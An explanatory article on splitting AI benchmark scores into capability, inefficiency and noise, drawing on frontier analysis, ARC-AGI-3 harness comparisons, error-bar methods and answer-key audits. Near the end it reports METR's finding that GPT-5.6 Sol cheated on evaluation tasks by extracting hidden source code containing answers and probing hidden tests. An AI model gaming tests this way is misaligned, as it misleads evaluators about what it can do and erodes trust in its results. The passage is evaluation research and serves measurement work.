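# Separating capability, inefficiency and noise in AI benchmark scores

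## What a benchmark score mixes together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers, researchers and buyers use benchmarks to compare AI models. A score depends on chance and resources as well as on what the model can do, although these users often read it as a measure of capability alone. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run of the same test usually gives a somewhat different score. The score also depends on the computing power used in training, the money spent on the test run, and the software that gives the model its tasks.

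Economists faced a similar problem when comparing farms, factories and hospitals, and that work led to two families of methods. Stochastic frontier analysis uses regression to estimate the best result possible with given resources, then splits each unit's deviation from that best into inefficiency and random noise. Data envelopment analysis uses linear programming to fit a boundary around the observed data and counts a unit's whole distance to the boundary as inefficiency. Both methods can treat AI models as the units.

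### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, on the foundation's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it consists of prompts, tools, memory handling and retries. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

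ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. A model configuration is a model plus its test settings, so each row below covers two configurations, one per harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
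| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The percentages compare the model's play with a baseline from human testers, rather than showing the share of games won, and a player who needs fewer actions scores higher. The harness mattered more than the effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that even with effort at "none", the Provider Adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points. The Provider Adapter run also cost less.

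ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. This is a sensible reporting policy, but it does not establish which score measures Astra's capability or what makes up the 37.2-point gap.

### The identity behind both methods

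Both families of methods rest on the same piece of bookkeeping:

y = f(x) + v − u

Here y is the score and x is the inputs, the resources an analyst compares it with. The term f(x) is the best-practice frontier, the highest score attainable from those inputs without luck. If x is a budget of $100 for the test run and the best use of $100 yields 70%, then f(x) = 70. Inefficiency, u, is any shortfall below that level that isn't due to chance, so it is zero or positive. A configuration that loses 10 points to a poor prompt has u = 10, and it will lose those points again on a repeat run. Noise, v, is the part that would change on a repeat run, and it can be positive or negative, such as +2 today and −3 tomorrow. With u = 10 and v = +2, the configuration scores 70 + 2 − 10 = 62%.

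The difference v − u, here −8, is the composed error. An analyst who knew f(x) exactly could learn only this difference from a single score. Another $100 configuration with u = 4 and v = −4 also scores 62%, although it has less than half the waste. A third, with no waste and a lucky v of +3, scores 73%, which is above the frontier.

Economists usually apply the identity to logarithms. *Frontier and Efficiency Analysis*, a textbook chapter, sets out this form term by term. Output equals f(x) times exp(v) times exp(−u), and efficiency is exp(−u), a number between 0 and 1. A configuration that scores 60% where 70% is attainable has an efficiency of 60/70, or 0.86. For costs, the sign of u flips because waste raises the bill. If best practice solves a task for 10 cents, a configuration that wastes 4 cents and saves 1 cent through luck costs 10 − 1 + 4 = 13 cents.

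According to TNW, OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (another word for the harness) and the evaluation run. Only the variation between runs counts as v in the identity. A different checkpoint or scaffold makes a different configuration, and its effect would recur on every repeat. A few points of v could well explain why the Provider Adapter scores vary between 96.7% and 99.9% in no clear order, but they cannot explain a 37-point gap. Chance may still have raised both headline figures a little, since each is the best of six results.

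### Farrell's yardstick

No engineering formula gives the maximum benchmark score a language model can reach for a given training budget. The economist Michael Farrell dealt with the same kind of problem in a 1957 paper on the efficiency of businesses. Førsund (2015), in *Economic perspectives on DEA*, explains that an analyst can learn about a frontier either from engineering knowledge of the production process or from the best practice among observed producers, and that Farrell recommended using observed producers. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Decision Making Units*, the paper that named data envelopment analysis (DEA), called the result "relative efficiency". They considered it somewhat less satisfactory than efficiency measured against a known technology, but said it was the usual case in empirical economics.

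Farrell measured technical efficiency by how far a producer could shrink all its inputs proportionally without reducing output. Suppose a configuration uses 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 4 tool calls per solved task, while the best observed configuration with the same mix uses 6,000 tokens and 3 calls. The first could cut both inputs to 75% of their present level without solving fewer tasks, so its technical efficiency is 0.75. At 1 cent per thousand tokens and 3 cents per call, the first configuration costs 20 cents per solved task and the second costs 15. If the cheapest configuration uses 9,000 tokens and one call, it costs 12 cents. The second configuration is therefore technically efficient but has the wrong mix of inputs for these prices. Its price efficiency, which later writers call allocative efficiency, is 12/15, or 0.8. The first configuration's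 overall efficiency is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Førsund notes that Farrell advised concentrating on technical efficiency, because errors in measured prices distort price efficiency and because a producer may have chosen its mix of inputs with past or future prices in mind. The same advice applies to AI benchmarks. If an analyst uses API price (the price of access through a company's programming interface) as the input, the result reflects the seller's pricing decisions as well as how efficiently the model uses resources, so a price cut raises measured efficiency even if the model is unchanged.

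A score measured against the best observed result also changes whenever a model beats that result. In July 2026 the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, scored 7.8%, or about 26% of the best. When Astra scored 62.7% in September, Sol's relative score fell to about 12%, although Sol had not changed.

### Three things called inefficiency

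The discussion so far has not specified x. Studies of language models define it in very different ways, so "inefficiency" refers to different failings from study to study.

One kind of inefficiency is weak performance for a model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025 and regressed their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on training compute, release period and developer. They called the variation left unexplained "model technical efficiency". Among the main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of this measure turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. In their regression, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1−p)),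 by 0.79, so a factor of 41 raises them by about 1.27, roughly the difference between scores of 35% and 65%. This measure does not isolate inefficiency, u, because the regression compares each model with the average rather than the best, and because the unexplained variation still includes each model's luck on the test.

A model can also cost too much to run for the score it gets. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) cites Farrell directly and divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs 8 cents per correct answer on average, while one that costs 5 cents and succeeds half the time costs 10 cents. The paper's frontier is the lowest cost per correct answer from any available model or human expert. Which model looks wasteful depends heavily on the task. For two-digit addition, OpenAI's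 o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, the expected cost per problem was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the small Llama, if a human expert is used whenever that is cheaper.

Cost can also depend on the method used to run a model. *CP-Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems for programming contests, compares several ways of running DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat by average API cost per problem and share of problems solved. One method, CodeSim, could have cut its cost by about 4.44% at the same score. That inefficiency comes from the method, so it is not evidence about the model. The analysis in *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) even includes factors outside the model and the method. Its output is a composite of seven benchmarks, and its inputs are energy per query and measures of a data centre's overhead, water use and carbon intensity.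 A model could therefore improve its standing by moving to a data centre on a cleaner grid, even if its answers stayed the same.

A score can also be low because the test setup draws out less than the model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction in place of truncation, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra a few weeks later showed a larger difference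 in the same direction.

The Astra table shows how the choice of x determines which of these failings u measures. One example, leaving noise aside, is the Standard run at maximum effort, which scored 62.7% and cost $26,098.

- If x is the Standard harness, the run is the best in its column and u is zero. The run at low effort has u = 45.2 points.
- If x is money, the run is badly inefficient. The Provider Adapter at high effort reached 99.9% for $7,281 less, so u = 37.2 points. In Farrell's terms of shrinking inputs, another run scored 98.6% at 66% of the cost.
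- If x is the model itself and the harness is free to vary, u is again 37.2 points. The figure is the same as with money, but it now measures how much the Standard harness left undrawn.
- If x is training compute, all twelve runs share one value, because they come from one model. Whether Astra is weak or strong for its compute is a question that only a comparison with other models can answer.

### Which term is the capability

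When x is training compute, f(x) is the score that the best developer would have got from the same compute. A model that falls short of f(x) because its developer used the compute less well lacks the missing ability, and no prompt will bring it out. The model's capability is therefore f(x) − u, and an analyst who wants to measure it should remove the noise, v, but not the inefficiency, u. The same applies when x is running cost, because an expensive model's capability doesn't depend on what a better configuration would have achieved for the same money.

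When a poor test setup causes u, the interpretation reverses. Here f(x) is what the model achieves with a good harness, so f(x) is its capability, and an analyst has to add u back to the score. Confusing the two kinds of u produces an error as large as u, which in Astra's case is more than a third of the scale.

The reversal depends on which harnesses count as fair, and the parties disagree about that. ARC Prize holds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to acquire any skill as efficiently as a human can, should be able to solve its games in the Standard harness. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the skill under test, so a model that keeps poor notes is less capable. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that doesn't retain it tests them under conditions they never otherwise meet. The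 Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings open to every API customer, provided that settings and cost are clearly reported.

Some limit on which harnesses count is necessary. TNW mentions a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. A harness could even contain the solutions, so if f(x) ranged over all possible harnesses, every model would have a capability of 100%. By Chollet's rule, 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do, because the Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. The right scores for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol are still 62.7% and 7.8%, both from the Standard harness.

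### Two frontiers, two ways to treat the gap

The word "frontier" has two meanings here. In the AI industry, a frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. The best-practice frontier is the highest score attainable from given inputs, whether those inputs are small or large. Llama-3.1-8B was never a frontier model, yet it was the cheapest of the ten models that Erol and colleagues compared on two-digit addition. GPT-4.5 was the top scorer in the last period that Mertens and colleagues studied because of its scale, but for its compute it stood lower among OpenAI's models than Llama 2 70B did among Meta's.

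The two families of methods differ in how they treat the gap between a score and the best-practice frontier. Stochastic frontier analysis, which two groups of economists introduced independently in 1977, splits the gap into noise, v, and inefficiency, u. Data envelopment analysis in its basic form has no v and assigns the whole gap to u. In the earlier example, three $100 configurations score 73%, 62% and 62%, and the true frontier is 70%. The envelope passes through the lucky 73%, so that configuration is rated fully efficient and the other two are each rated 11 points inefficient, when the true figures are 10 and 4. A stochastic frontier fitted to many such configurations could attribute part of the 73% to luck. It would still give the two at 62% the same estimate of u, because they have the same composed error, and it requires assumptions about the shape of the frontier and the statistical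 distributions of v and u. Data envelopment analysis needs none of those assumptions, but it does need v to be small. If scores at this budget vary by half a point from run to run, the envelope's error hardly matters, but if they vary by five points, a good part of the inefficiency it reports is luck.

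## Measuring the noise in a score directly

An analyst can check whether the noise v is small enough for data envelopment analysis by estimating the size of each source of error in a benchmark score, with a formula or a repeated experiment, before fitting a frontier. Some of these errors raise scores as often as they lower them, but others shift scores in only one direction and are easy to mistake for inefficiency or capability.

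### The draw of questions

A benchmark contains a few hundred of the questions its makers could have written. A model that happens to do well on those questions scores higher than it would have on another set of equal difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a large unseen population, and the score as an estimate of the model's average over that population.

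The size of the error follows in a few steps. A question marked right or wrong behaves like a coin toss that comes up "right" with probability p, and such a toss has a variance of p(1 − p). The score is the average of n tosses, and averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of that:

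SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on 300 questions, this gives a standard error of √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 44.3% to 55.7%. Halving the standard error would take 1,200 questions. On the log-odds scale, where a small change in p is multiplied by 1/(p(1 − p)), the standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)) = 1/√75, or 0.115. For a score of 90% on the same 300 questions, the standard error is smaller in points (1.7) but larger in log-odds (0.19).

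Whether this error belongs in v depends on what counts as repeating the measurement, because a rerun on the same questions doesn't change which questions were drawn. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the effect of the draw "data noise" and the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question "prediction noise". If the questions are the goal, as with a list of important open problems, only prediction noise matters. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability, so both kinds matter. In a frontier analysis, part of the data noise cancels because every model takes the same test, and an unusually hard set of questions lowers the whole frontier along with the scores. The data noise that stays in v is specific to each model, whose strengths may happen to match the questions.

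### Two models on the same test

Suppose model A solves 168 of 300 questions (56%) and model B solves 150 (50%). If they had taken separate tests, the variances of the two scores would add, and the standard error of the difference would be 4.1 points. The 6-point lead would be 1.5 standard errors, below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. At this test length, two models near 50% would need to be 8 points apart to reach that threshold.

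But both models took the same test, so an analyst can compare them question by question. Suppose both solve 121 questions, A alone solves 47, B alone solves 29, and neither solves the other 103. The difference on each question is +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of (47 + 29)/300 − 0.06², or 0.25. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points, so A's 6-point lead is 2.1 standard errors. Miller calls this paired comparison a "free" reduction in variance. It works because models tend to get the same questions wrong, and the more their results correlate, the smaller the error.

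Wang measured the paired error for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, as in the example above. A leaderboard reader can therefore estimate the noise in a lead from only the scores and the number of questions. On a 300-question test, where one score has a standard error of 2.9 points, a lead of less than 1.96 × 2.9, or 5.7 points, is within the noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to more than two models. With two models, its test statistic is the square of the ordinary paired statistic.

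All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, and many benchmarks break that assumption. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it. The correction adds to the variance the products of the deviations of every two questions in the same group:

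SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, and s̄ is the overall average. If the 300 questions came as 60 passages with five questions each, and results within a passage had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple and the standard error would rise from 2.9 to 5.0 points. In Miller's measurements on Anthropic models, correcting for grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, but by only a tenth on RACE-H, which is a reading test like DROP. Wang's rule of thumb leaves this correction out, so it makes small leads look more reliable than they are on tests with strong grouping.

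### The same test, run twice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score changes when the same evaluation is repeated. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two randomness settings and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the problem.

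Runs still differed at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, because the software that runs large models handles rounding and parallel computation slightly differently each time. For Qwen3-32B in one harness, the standard deviation even rose, from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since it can turn a removable error into a permanent one. If a model gets a true/false question right 60% of the time, temperature zero makes it right every time, and if it gets the question right 40% of the time, temperature zero makes it wrong every time. This removes the variation between runs but makes questions differ more from one another, so the score depends more on which questions are sampled. Wang found this trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction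 noise at 0.8, while the total was the same.

The standard error formula for a single run already includes noise from both the questions and the answers, so an analyst should not add the run-to-run variation on top. Miller gives the split for a test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Of the total variance of 1/4 per question, 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from the answers. Averaging K answers per question divides the answer part by K, which reduces the total variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-answer value. With 300 such questions, the standard error is 2.9 points with one answer each and 2.0 with four, and more answers cannot reduce it below about 1.7.

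The SWE-bench results are similar. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness, and the formula gives a total error of 2.1 points for that score. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 1.5 points. Subtracting the variances leaves an error of about 1.5 points from the draw of tasks, so averaging reruns can remove only about half the total variance. An error bar based only on reruns omits the variance from the draw of tasks, a mistake Wang finds in published benchmarks.

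Averaging and pairing work best together. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points before an analyst can reliably tell which is better without either method. Either method alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

Analysts can also test their error bars by comparing two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. Any difference that looks significant is then a false alarm. The paper cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that holds generally, the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

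Run-to-run variation also makes it harder to say what a model can do. Given five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. A user who can recognise a correct answer and retry would see a success rate close to the higher figure, while the lower figure is more relevant to a user who needs the model to succeed every time.

### Wrong answer keys

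Some benchmark questions have a wrong official answer, and others have no single right answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen well-known benchmarks for such questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected the wrong official answers, deleted the faulty questions, and called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks". The method misses a bad question if every model gives the official answer, so the count of faults is a minimum.

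Researchers deleted 26 of 300 sampled questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and corrected one. In SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, they deleted 27 of 300 and corrected three. The models averaged 18.8 errors on the original SVAMP sample and 4.3 on the cleaned one, so 77% of the apparent errors came from the benchmark. For GSM8K the share was 48%. Most of the logic tests had few or no faults because a program had generated them.

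On SVAMP, faulty questions lower the average model's score by almost 5 points. Rerunning the test would not recover those points, and the standard error would not reveal the loss. Strong models lose more than weak ones, which would have missed some of the faulty questions anyway. Faulty questions therefore narrow the gaps between scores at the top of the scale, where most comparisons between leading models take place.

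Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audited the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The audit found defects in 28 of them, such as instructions that demand too much or checks that test too little. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents (models working in a harness) rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). The defects therefore matter little for deciding which agent is better, but they matter more for a frontier analysis, which uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

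### Checkpoints

A model's score also fluctuates during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, evaluated 465 language models (their abstract counts 375) on 30 benchmarks to measure this. For models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scores on the science test ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 training checkpoints, although nothing of substance changed between them. If the fluctuations are roughly normal, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so this noise is usually smaller than the noise from the draw of questions.

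They also trained 20 more models of this size, ten with different random starting values and ten with the training data in a different order. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Using checkpoints takes much less compute than training new models, so they define noise as the standard deviation over the final checkpoints and signal as the largest gap between any two models, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well (R² of 0.63) whether a ranking of small models on a benchmark would hold for larger models trained on the same data.

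A checkpoint's score depends partly on luck in training, which stays the same when the test is rerun. An analyst studying how well developers turn training compute into performance has to count that luck in the noise term v, and measuring it means training the model again. Nobody retrains a large model for this purpose, so the study has to estimate this part of v from small models or leave it mixed in with the inefficiency term u.

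### Crashes and machine limits

When a benchmark has a model work on a computer, tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's answers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) varied the memory and processing power available to each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Under strict limits, the system killed any task that exceeded its allowance even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error. The rate fell to 2.1% at three times the allowance and 0.5% with no cap.

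Between the strict limit and three times the allowance, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in the success rate was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the allowance, errors fell by a further 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4, as the model succeeded with methods that the tighter limits ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Going from the strictest setting to no cap raised the success rate by 6 points in total (p < 0.01). On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

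Extra memory mostly removes accidental crashes, up to about three times the allowance. Beyond that, it is a resource like money and tokens, so an analyst should list it with them under x. Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on such tests unless the machine settings are known and match.

Terminal-Bench has since followed Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and answers that exceed the output token limit.

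### A whole leaderboard at once

The measurements so far take one source of variation at a time. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) splits up the variation in a whole leaderboard. It uses more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of freely available models on six benchmarks. Its statistical model explains each score by the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted it, its deployment type (such as a chat model or a merger of other models), and all combinations of these factors.

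| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| All combinations of these except the four-way one | 27.3% |
| Residual, with the four-way combination | 15.0% |

The benchmark's large share only means that some tests are harder than others. The contributor accounts for about 15% of the rest, more than architecture and deployment type together. The contributor category is a grouping from the leaderboard's metadata, and it also reflects things like missing documentation. Hardy and colleagues stress that its effect is not random noise, since it reflects differences in training data, compute and tuning that the leaderboard does not record. These differences would persist in any rerun, so in the identity they belong in u or in inputs missing from x.

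The study also measures how far a general rule relating model size to scores can be trusted. It regresses scores on the logarithm of the number of parameters and lets the slope vary between benchmarks, contributors and the other categories. Reliability is the square of the average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. For raw scores it is 0.53, so if tenfold growth in size brought 10 points on average, the standard deviation across settings would be about 9.4 points.

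Reliability is 0.97 for a latent factor, a general ability that the researchers infer from the pattern of right and wrong answers on all six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues warn that this figure is not directly interchangeable with the raw-score reliability of 0.53, so the increase can't all be attributed to removing noise. The raw figure covers differences between benchmarks, and a factor common to all six leaves most of those out. In the study's breakdown, terms that involve the benchmark make up 53% of the variance in slopes. Without them, the raw-score reliability would already be about 0.70.

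Controlling for these influences changed the overall order only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.86), but just one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1% on the general factor. Models in the leaderboard's top 1% are the most likely to set a best-practice frontier.

### Errors that push one way

The identity gives v both signs and u only one. The table sorts the sources of error by the same criterion.

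| Source | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of questions | up or down | more questions, paired comparison |
| Variation between answers | up or down | averaging over reruns |
| Choice of checkpoint | up or down | averaging over checkpoints |
| Crashes, timeouts, truncated answers | down | looser limits, rerunning crashed tasks |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer keys | almost always down | correcting or deleting questions |
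| Contamination (test questions in the training data) | up | new, unpublished questions |

Crashes are the clearest case of an error that can be mistaken for inefficiency. If a configuration would solve 60% of the tasks and crashes hit 5.8% of them at random, it scores 56.5% on average. A hundred reruns would still average about 56.5%, so an analyst would attribute the missing 3.5 points to u, although the evaluator's machines caused the loss. Anthropic's figures suggest that the true loss is often smaller, because crashes tend to hit tasks that the model would have failed. Refusals are harder to classify. They recur on every run, so by definition they belong in u, but if the model was trained to refuse, the shortfall reflects the developer's policy.

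Contamination raises scores. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions and would solve half of the rest, it scores 55% instead of 50%. The extra 5 points appear on every run, so reruns make a contaminated model look reliably good. Errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a score can also become biased upward, for instance when a developer releases whichever checkpoint scored highest on the test.

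A scoring rule can matter more than any of these. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR reports results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. METR worked out the time horizon under three rules:

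| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each interval shows the effect of chance under one rule about what to count. The intervals are wide because few of the tasks are long, and discarding the attempts widens them further by leaving several of the most informative long tasks without any data. More runs would narrow each interval, but around a different number for each rule. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest because the rules count different things.

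Counting every cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to solve any of those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh for some of them. Counting them all as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, and it regards anything as long as 270 hours as well beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

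## Score scales, inputs and the average performance line

Before comparing a score with the resources behind it, an analyst has to settle the score scale and the model's inputs as well as the noise. The size of a gap between two scores depends on the scale, and a model's expected score depends on the inputs the analyst records for it. An error in either usually looks like inefficiency.

### Percentages near 0% and 100%

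Raising a model's score from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of its errors, but raising it from 90% to 95% removes half. The log-odds scale reflects this difference by replacing the score p with ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The log-odds value is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit.

| Change in score | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Log-odds gained |
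|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1% | 0.70 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |

The log-odds scale suits benchmarks because their questions differ in difficulty. If most questions are of medium difficulty, a steady gain in ability adds few correct answers at first, many in the middle of the range and few near the top, so the score follows an S-shaped curve. If difficulty follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the log-odds of the score rise linearly with ability. A straight line fitted to the raw percentages would eventually predict scores above 100%.

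The choice of scale can change which of two configurations looks more inefficient. Suppose configuration A scores 90% where best practice gives 95%, and configuration B scores 50% where best practice gives 56%. B has the larger shortfall in percentage points (6 against 5), but A has the larger shortfall in log-odds (0.75 against 0.24).

Log-odds are also misleading when the floor isn't 0% or the ceiling isn't 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing earns 25% on a test with four answer options, and that errors in a benchmark can hold every model below 100%. The usual correction for guessing is (p − g)/(1 − g), where p is the raw score and g is the score from guessing, so 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. Faulty questions are harder to correct for. If 5% of questions have a wrong answer key and every model fails them,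 models that would otherwise score 99% and 90% score 94% and 85.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 2.4 to 1.0 log-odds.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single benchmark separates models well only in the middle of its range, so comparisons over several years need many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and rests on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of a model on a benchmark:

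expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. In log-odds, the formula is α(C − D), a straight line. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, an early puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

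Models scored on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model X scores 60% on benchmark 1, model Y scores 60% on benchmark 2, and model Z was scored on both, with 80% on the first and 30% on the second. If the two benchmarks have equal slopes, X is 0.98 log-odds below Z and Y is 1.25 above Z. Y is therefore 2.23 log-odds ahead of X, although their raw scores are the same.

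Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using Bayesian statistics, which gives a distribution of plausible values for each. The published index value is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models have no interval because Epoch measures the other models' uncertainty relative to them.

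The intervals are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. In Epoch AI's table of models released up to August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 1.4-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol equals about five weeks of progress. The table gives little support for ranking the three models, although their overlapping intervals do not prove a tie, because errors in the benchmark difficulties move all three scores together. Intervals are wider for models with little data. GPT-4's runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and in an older edition of the table it ran from 114.6 to 132.7.

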